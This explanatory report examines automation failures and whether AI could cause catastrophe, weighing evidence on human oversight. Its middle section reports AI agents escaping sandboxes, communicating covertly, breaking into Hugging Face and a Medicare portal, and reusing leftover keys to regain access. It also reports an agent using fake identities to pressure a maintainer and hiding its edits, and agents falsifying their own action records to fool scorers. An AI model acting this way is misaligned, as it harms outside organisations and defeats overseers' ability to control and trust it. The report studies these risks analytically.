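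On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed customers' Windows computers by sending out a faulty update to its software, which runs deep inside the operating system. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed treatment.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. IT staff often had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete one file. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online after ten days. Customers can therefore face days of manual work even when a supplier corrects a shared fault within hours.

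In the third case, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted the services of more than 1,000 companies on 19 and 20 October 2025. No outside update or attacker was involved. Amazon attributes the outage to two copies of a program that kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date. One copy was running late and put an old list of addresses in place just as the other was deleting old lists. This left the list empty, so other software couldn't find the database. The program couldn't repair the error, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

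Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but normal operation took about 15 hours to return because other Amazon services that relied on the database had built up backlogs. This was a small cascade inside one company, and it continued after engineers fixed the original fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest of these failures each involved a single aircraft. Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total.

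The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft had the same problem and stopped it by switching off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but their aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The manual fallback didn't work in the conditions that the failure had created.

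Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, among them a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and manuals that didn't tell pilots about MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the 387 aircraft in service. Boeing changed the software so that it compared two sensors, and US regulators let the aircraft fly again after 20 months.

### The figures together

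| Failure | What the automation did | Scale | Time to restore | Who restored it, and how | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Alarm software stalled, so operators missed the early failures | Area with 50 million people | Under 30 hours in New York State; up to 4 days elsewhere in the US | Dispatchers and power station crews, starting from areas that still had power | About 90 excess deaths in New York City |
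| Flash crash, 2010 | A program sold faster as trading volume rose | Almost 8,000 securities traded that day | Minutes | An automatic pause, then returning buyers | None known |
| Ukraine grid attack, 2015 | Control systems obeyed the attackers' commands | About 225,000 customers | 3–6 hours for power; over 2 months for normal control | Crews closed breakers by hand | None known |
| NotPetya, 2017 | An update delivered malware, which then copied itself | Companies in many countries; 45,000 PCs at Maersk | About 10 days at Maersk | IT staff rebuilt machines while others worked manually | None known |
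| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Software pushed the nose down on false readings | 2 aircraft lost, 387 grounded | 20 months until US regulators lifted the grounding | Engineers changed the software and regulators approved it | 346 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An update crashed the machines that received it | 8.5 million devices | About 10 days for 99% | IT staff, often one machine at a time | None known |
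| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Generators disconnected one after another | About 55 million people | About 12 hours for Portugal's grid and 16 for Spain's | Grid operators, using black starts and foreign connections | 8 reported; about 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days |
| AWS outage, 2025 | A program emptied a list of addresses | More than 1,000 companies | About 15 hours | Engineers corrected the list by hand and cleared backlogs | None known |

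No deaths are known to have resulted from the CrowdStrike outage, but some may have occurred. The first reports on both blackouts left out most of the deaths that statistical studies later estimated. A patient whose treatment a hospital postponed because of the CrowdStrike outage could have died without anyone recording the connection.

### How often people had to step in

Eight famous cases are a poor sample, because they are famous for being large or strange. The VOID, a public collection of reports on software incidents, is a broader source. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 of its reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "self-healing", and found 459 matches. After reading and sorting them, she kept 189 in which automation had played a part. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of those incidents.

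In these incidents, automation could detect the problem, contribute to it, hinder the repair or help with it, and it could do more than one of these in the same incident. So the 75% doesn't mean that automation caused all these incidents, or that it was useless in the ones where people stepped in.

A more serious problem with the sample is that companies choose which incidents to write up, and they will rarely report a fault that an automated system corrects in two seconds. The true share of faults that need a person could therefore be far below 75%. A random sample of 189 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, but this sample wasn't random. The reports also come from software, where an engineer can often reverse a change from a desk, so we can't use them to estimate how often a water company would need someone to turn a valve.

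The finding does support the narrower claim that, among incidents serious or interesting enough for a company to publish, the automation usually couldn't finish the repair alone. The AWS outage fits this pattern, as does the failure of FirstEnergy's backup server, which copied the fault it was supposed to protect against. Nash also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), who observed that fixing a system is likely to take more knowledge than running it day to day. If so, companies that keep only enough staff for normal operation may lose the people they need most in an emergency.

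### Fast failure and slow repair

These failures support the first half of the argument from dependence fairly well. The people involved had consented to the automation, by installing it or accepting its updates, and that was enough for it to cause harm that none of them wanted, including a blackout and two plane crashes. Only the attack on Ukraine's grid clearly needed insiders to cooperate, and they did so unknowingly. The human attackers in Ukraine and behind NotPetya did intend harm, but if an AI had taken their place, no human would have consented to it.

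The failures also spread much faster than people could repair them. The Iberian cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring Portugal's grid took about 12 hours, 480 times as long. CrowdStrike's update was available for 78 minutes, and the cleanup took roughly 185 times as long. Whether a failure becomes a catastrophe depends on how much people lose before the repairs catch up. Showing that it spreads faster than people can repair it isn't enough, because that was true in several of these cases and none came close to being a catastrophe.

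Here the record supports the sceptics. Services were restored within hours or days, mostly by people, with some help from automatic protection. The highest death toll, from the 737 MAX, was thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe as defined here. Those crashes also left no time for repairs, whereas a city without power has reserves that last a while.

Decades of growing dependence on automation could have produced a failure that killed a hundred thousand people in one region, but none of the eight cases came near that. This is some evidence that such failures are uncommon, at least when they happen by accident. We could not have observed a failure that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it, but a regional disaster would have left plenty of witnesses.

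The record is less useful for longer or wider failures. Most people in the two blackouts had power again within about a day, so the death estimates don't cover the third week of an outage, when stored food, fuel and medicine have run out. Multiplying a daily figure from Spain by twenty would be unreliable.

Many of the recoveries also relied on something the failure hadn't reached. New York drew on the western section of its grid, and Spain drew on power from France and Morocco. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* (2018), NotPetya wiped all of Maersk's copies of the data that controlled access to its network, except for one in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the computer. Staff carried that copy to England and rebuilt from it. A failure that hit every country at once would leave fewer undamaged places to start from, although a power station capable of a black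 start wouldn't need power from a neighbouring grid.

### Repairs against an opponent

In the six accidents, nothing was working against the repair crews. Amazon's program didn't empty the list again after engineers corrected it, and no one was causing new faults on FirstEnergy's power lines. An AI that wanted the power to stay off could also attack the repairs, so recovery from an accident may be a poor guide to recovery from such an AI.

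The attack on Ukraine's power grid is the best available test of whether crews can restore service while attackers work against the repairs. The attackers destroyed equipment and blocked phone calls, but crews still restored power in three to six hours. Crews don't have to regain control of the network before switching a substation to manual operation. After the switch, an attacker can't use the network to open the substation's breakers unless someone reconnects it.

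But it was a small test. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low on a national scale, because the outage was short and reached a very small share of the country's consumers. The attackers struck three companies within half an hour and didn't keep attacking for weeks. They also attacked distribution, where crews could restore supply by closing breakers. That wouldn't have been enough if the attackers had destroyed large machinery.

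NotPetya caused much wider damage, but it was a fixed program. It couldn't detect that Maersk was rebuilding from a copy in Ghana and attack that copy. A capable AI might, and it might also send false instructions to crews or infect the replacement computers. It would have to keep its access while thousands of people disconnected machines to remove it, and none of these eight cases shows whether an AI could do that.

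Ukraine's crews had an advantage because they could run equipment by hand, which lets workers take it away from an attacker piece by piece. Without that fallback, workers have to rebuild the control system before service returns, possibly while the attacker is still inside it. New York's dispatchers also credited constant communication for their quick recovery in 2003, but phone calls and computer networks are among the first things an AI attacker could try to disrupt.

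## Have AI systems already acted on outside systems without permission?

Yes. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computers without permission from the owners or from the people running the agents. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from tests, many of them designed to measure how well an agent could hack. Most of the evidence was supplied by the organisations that ran the tests, which had the best view of what happened but also some reason to play it down.

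### Agents with orders to attack something else

The largest known case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in July on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent model built for internal research. Each agent had to attack one assigned program from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents could install software packages from an internal server but had no permission to use the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

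OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluation organisation, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to leave messages on the package server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents also reached the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

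Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. They got from one of those processes to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The internal research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

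OpenAI reports damage to software, accounts and data, but not to physical equipment. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and later shut the research model down.

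The events before the attack are relevant to whether an AI could keep access while people try to remove it. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. After the server broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages and a different flaw that let them out. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

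New agents kept arriving, and some could use what others had left, but no single agent resisted the engineers for weeks. For a defender, a series of agents like this may be nearly as bad as one persistent agent, though it continues only if somebody keeps starting new ones.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It had also told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor whose test environment it used.

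The three models involved behaved differently when they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It reached several hundred rows of live data over four runs. In every run it eventually wrote that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour.
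- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped without anyone intervening.

Anthropic reports no physical effects. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they hadn't stopped them either.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have obtained internet access, including those where it never came across a real target, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real companies when it can. Even at this rate, a million runs would include about 43 like these, and companies run agents in very large numbers.

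### An agent looking up statistics

An Australian case is in some ways more worrying, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that required finding information online about public spending on medicine. The agent was allowed to use the internet, but not to enter private systems. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June, after failing to get some of the information, the agent got around the restrictions on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

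The portal held no individual patient or financial records. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. There are no reports that it disrupted health services or affected any equipment. Three other public bodies may also have had intrusions, but the Australian government hadn't confirmed this when it announced the breach.

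There is no report of anyone stopping the agent. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Information Age's later article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) points to delays in Canberra as well.

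The public record is probably incomplete, because a company can take two months to find a breach in its own records and the victim may not notice it at all. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI disclosed six other cases of misaligned behaviour the week before the Medicare announcement.

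### An agent that tried to recruit a person

In late July, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test, in which agents attacked a simulated network. The unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of those runs. AISI had given the agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

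Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, whose approval it needed, and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used.

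A human maintainer refused the code. Then, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have helped the agent unknowingly, like the technician with the fake email. The incident tests that situation better than the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because the maintainer controlled something the agent was trying to get and didn't know an experiment was going on. It shows that an agent will try this without anyone suggesting it and that ordinary caution can defeat it, but one attempt isn't enough to estimate how many maintainers would have approved the code.

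### Did the agents want to cause harm?

METR used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack when it was busiest. The model classified 97 of them as wanting access to, or information about, the program that scored their test. METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Many of the agents were looking for a way to cheat because a mistake in the test had made their tasks impossible.

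A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). AISI also thinks its agents were trying to complete their task, though it is unsure when they recognised that their targets were real. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, but it is fairly plausible because the models had been given false instructions. The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, and OpenAI itself describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

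An agent can do a lot of damage without aiming to, like the cost-cutting grid AI in the earlier example. But an agent that oversteps its task has less reason to continue once doing so stops being useful, whereas one whose goal was to keep a country's power off would keep looking for another way in. One of the main organisers among OpenAI's agents was looking for a way through Hugging Face's machines to the programs it was supposed to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to give up on that route, although METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

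The agents' restraint made little difference to the outcome. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another had a key it could have used to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did not use the key that way, but it continued the intrusion. A third reasoned that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

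At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% did so in small tests, by making it look as though they had run a different command. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer and very rarely wrote about deceiving people. Still, an AI would need this kind of ability to make a draining reservoir look full to a waterworks operator.

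METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Its evidence about the agents' motives also comes largely from other AI models' summaries of what the agents wrote while working, and METR says those models are often unreliable. So there is good evidence that agents exceed their tasks, but much weaker evidence about what else they might be willing to do.

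OpenAI had agreed to an attack on test programs, but Hugging Face hadn't agreed to anything. Nobody at either company helped the agents. But on 27 June OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server to communicate, and the on-call staff decided the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The decision comes close to acquiescence, although the staff evidently didn't understand what the agents might do next.

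### Attacks on simulated networks

Controlled tests can measure ability more systematically than accidents can. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. On one range, an AI agent completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later round of testing the result was 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. It matters more that an agent can link dozens of steps without human guidance, since an attack on a real organisation would also require many steps to succeed.

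A cyber range is in some ways easier to attack than a real network. It has no active defenders who might notice the intruder partway through, disconnect a machine or change the passwords. A failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, whereas on a real network it could set off an alarm and ruin the next attempt. The designers have also normally made sure that there is a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

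The July incidents partly make up for the missing defenders because they involved real ones. Hugging Face is a working technology company with its own security staff, yet the agents gained administrator access, then lost it about two days after they first took files from its servers. The agent in AISI's incident failed against a careful maintainer. Defenders therefore make a difference, but they don't reliably keep agents out.

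These incidents, like simulations, are also biased, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all removed safeguards that normally accompany the models. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. An ordinary customer's agent might therefore have failed to do the same things. This is less reassuring about an AI acting inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's research model did.

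### From a network to a pump

Someone with administrator access to the servers of a company like Hugging Face can stop its service, change it or copy its contents without needing access to any other system. At a waterworks, the office network may hold email, bills and maintenance records, while a control system on another network runs the pumps. An AI with access only to the office network could read every document there but couldn't start a pump.

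To get from the office network to the control network, an AI needs a connection between them or a person who will carry something across. It then has to work out what the equipment does. Software tends to follow common standards, but a controller's settings mean little to someone who doesn't know which pump fills which reservoir. Some of that information may be in the office documents. Finally, it has to give commands that the equipment will accept and that operators won't immediately reverse.

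None of the four main incidents tested any of these steps. OpenAI's agents could perhaps have shut down parts of Hugging Face, but a website going offline is far less serious than a city losing its water.

However, the separation between networks isn't dependable everywhere. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers crossed it through the distributors' own remote connections. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists separate operational networks among the long-standing security assumptions challenged by advanced AI. One reason is that operators themselves are bringing AI into their operations.

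Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company that uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with the documents the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired operator with little time accepts the advice, so the attacker affects the grid without entering the control network. This example is hypothetical, not a test result, and it requires the operator to cooperate unknowingly.

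The 2026 record comes close to establishing the premise that an AI can issue, corrupt or withhold commands for services that consist entirely of software. Agents gained high-level access that nobody had given them at a company that was defending itself, and at least one of them could have interrupted the service. For pumps, valves and breakers, the incidents show that an AI agent can get into a defended organisation, which had been in doubt. An agent that got as far into a utility whose office and control networks were poorly separated might well reach the controls, and a small utility presumably has fewer security staff than Hugging Face. But that is an inference from success against web servers. The record is also not evidence that an agent could do the same at hundreds of utilities and keep control of them for weeks, which a catastrophe would probably require.

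## Would people notice and step in?

People decide how much authority to give a machine, so they could decline to give an AI enough to cause a catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing. But they doubt that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI could be better at running a power grid than any engineer and still be unable to harm the grid if nobody had connected it.

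They expect organisations to make such connections slowly. The version of the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, cites their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Regulators also restrict dangerous uses. They supervise medical devices, and after the flash crash of 2010 they introduced new automatic pauses in trading. Companies have their own reasons to be cautious. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said he expects AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to correct mistakes.

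Self-driving cars are better evidence about risks that quickly cost companies money than about risks that don't. A car that hits people costs its maker money within weeks. A grid AI that leaves slightly too little spare capacity may save its owner money for ten years before a cold night exposes the mistake, and by then other operators may have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets fail when companies don't bear the cost of poor safety, and they want regulation to correct this. To explain why adoption is slow, they also describe a sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alerts. But hospitals were already using the tool when it made these errors.

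Careful delegation also doesn't protect against an AI that breaks into systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring that calls for a human only when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and actions that people can undo. They also recommend "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. They don't recommend having a person approve every action, because they think this usually leads the person to approve actions without checking them, or makes the system so slow that a less safe competitor wins. If each of a waterworks' 50 pump stations started a pump ten times a day, an operator would have to approve a start about every three minutes, day and night, and nearly all of them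 would be fine.

In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling an AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic then broke into real organisations. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they concede that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during testing. They still think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and needs more investment.

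They take some comfort from the incidents, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Paul Christiano, by contrast, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. It differed mainly in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for full control. The disagreement is largely about whether warnings will keep arriving before serious harm does. They have so far, but OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records, which would have been plenty of time to do damage.

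### Nuclear launch

Governments are clearest about requiring human approval for nuclear launches. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to nuclear decisions, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* in War on the Rocks. Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The other two nuclear-armed countries are Israel and North Korea.

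These are statements of principle, and their wording varies. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, calls human approval necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means or how to hold each other to it. Recent diplomacy has added little. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* describes their language as modest and non-committal. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted.

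Even so, the principle blocks the simplest route to an AI-caused nuclear war, in which an AI sends the launch order itself. As long as the nuclear states keep to it, an AI would need people's active cooperation to launch. Scharre and Depp also report that bringing AI into nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon.

However, the people cooperating might be badly misinformed. A president who orders a launch because of false radar data has still formally approved it. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may choose from a list of responses that an algorithm has generated, and may trust the algorithm over their own judgement. Another article in War on the Rocks warns that errors can spread undetected through complex command systems whether or not a human makes the decision.

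During a false alarm, a person can check the warning against knowledge from outside the system that issued it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He only had to report a malfunction to act on his doubt.

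Leaders may have a reason to give up this protection. An enemy might take a nuclear threat more seriously if an attack on an ally would trigger a response that no one could call off. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explores this possibility with an experiment, which Fakti.bg summarises in *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. More than 100 British MPs and 1,000 members of the public read a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. In one version humans would decide whether to carry out the threat, and in the other an automated system would.

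Members of the public who read the automated version were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use the weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants didn't change their position, and a survey can't show what a government would do in a real crisis. But the results suggest automation could make a threat more effective, which gives leaders a motive to remove the human. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, that could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator under certain conditions. A fully automated version would have its leaders' prior consent and need nobody's approval at the time of launch.

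### Noticing, understanding and acting in time

Most automated systems don't wait for approval, so people have to intervene after something has started to go wrong. Someone has to notice the fault, understand it, have the authority to act, and act in time.

**Detection** can fail because people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Autopilot, and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable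 misuse by the driver had apparently played a part.

A second source of information helps if people believe it. AISI's staff acted on the alert about unusual data and stopped their agents, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their frozen screens over the phone calls from other companies.

**Understanding** is harder when a system produces too much information at once. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, apparently without recognising the stall, even though a stall warning was sounding. Kahn and colleagues partly blame the flurry of other warnings.

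More time doesn't necessarily correct a misunderstanding. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches after a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The prosecutions went on for years despite substantial evidence against the system, as managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves. But people don't always need a full explanation before they step in. Hugging Face's staff locked out the intruders before anyone told them these were OpenAI's agents.

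People with the authority to step in also need the means to do so. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, from oversight, which is watching others act without acting directly. For example, an auditor who reads last month's pump records has oversight but can't refill the reservoir tonight.

It's also not obvious that a human should always have the final word. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that stop pilots from flying outside a safe range, while Boeing aircraft traditionally give warnings that pilots can override. Kahn and colleagues note that both companies' aircraft are very safe.

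**Acting in time** may be impossible without preparation. Nobody could have diagnosed and stopped the Iberian blackout during the 90 seconds in which it spread. For failures this fast, engineers have to build in the intervention beforehand, like the automatic trading pause that halted the flash crash. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about nuclear reactors, where narrow automated tools handle what is too fast for people and humans keep control of the overall system. Slow failures leave more room for human judgement. A reservoir that takes six hours to empty gives an operator time to phone someone at the site, if something prompts the operator to call.

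### Losing the skill to take over

Even an alert operator with the right authority may no longer know how to do the job by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her influential 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill deteriorates without use, so even an experienced operator may lose it after years of watching a screen. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job requires more skill than normal.

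Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. They have skills that the next generation of operators won't have, so the loss of skill is easy to miss at first.

The crash of Air France 447 may be an example of automation leaving people less able to step in. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that cockpit automation had eroded pilots' skills by leaving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions. They add that automation has made flying much safer overall, so airlines could not simply remove it to keep pilots in practice.

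The best-known recent evidence that AI has this effect comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The fall was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

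If the AI caused the fall, it did so quickly, and in doctors who were still performing many examinations without it. But the study was observational, and the doctors' total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so they may have been more tired or hurried. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations in which they used AI, lower than their rate before they had AI. Unless the AI made them worse even while they were using it, something else probably contributed. The study makes skill loss a plausible risk of working with AI, but it doesn't establish the size of that risk, and it didn't test whether the skill would return with practice.

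Utilities may be more exposed than hospitals, because these doctors kept practising on real patients every week, while a water company might go years without running its pumps by hand.

### Supervising an AI agent

Supervising an AI agent differs from watching a pump, because an agent can propose a long series of unfamiliar actions and explain each one convincingly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. An agent drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people could take part in each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in when needed as the agent carried it out. But participants too readily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

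Outside experiments, users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93% of its requests for permission, the company reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But careless approval usually turns out as well as careful approval. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 999 times and finish work much earlier, and those 999 approvals would give them no reason to read more carefully.

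An AI might also persuade its supervisor to approve a dangerous action. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't settle this, because people often give to charity willingly, as the 2025 essay had already pointed out about a similar test. A supervisor who approves a dangerous switching order, by contrast, could lose their job or hurt someone.

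All this evidence comes from people doing fairly ordinary work. Someone monitoring a power station might pay closer attention, but they might also pay less if they were tired, alone and used to a system that had worked perfectly for years.

### What training and design can change

Defenders of oversight can reply that these are failures of particular arrangements, and that organisations can choose better ones. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems similar enough to test this, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input while a person supervises. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default, and critics said its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy has several qualified sailors help to identify each radar contact, and its training manuals warn that parts of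 the system may be wrong.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to confirm the target before firing, and did. This confirmation was almost no safeguard, because the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

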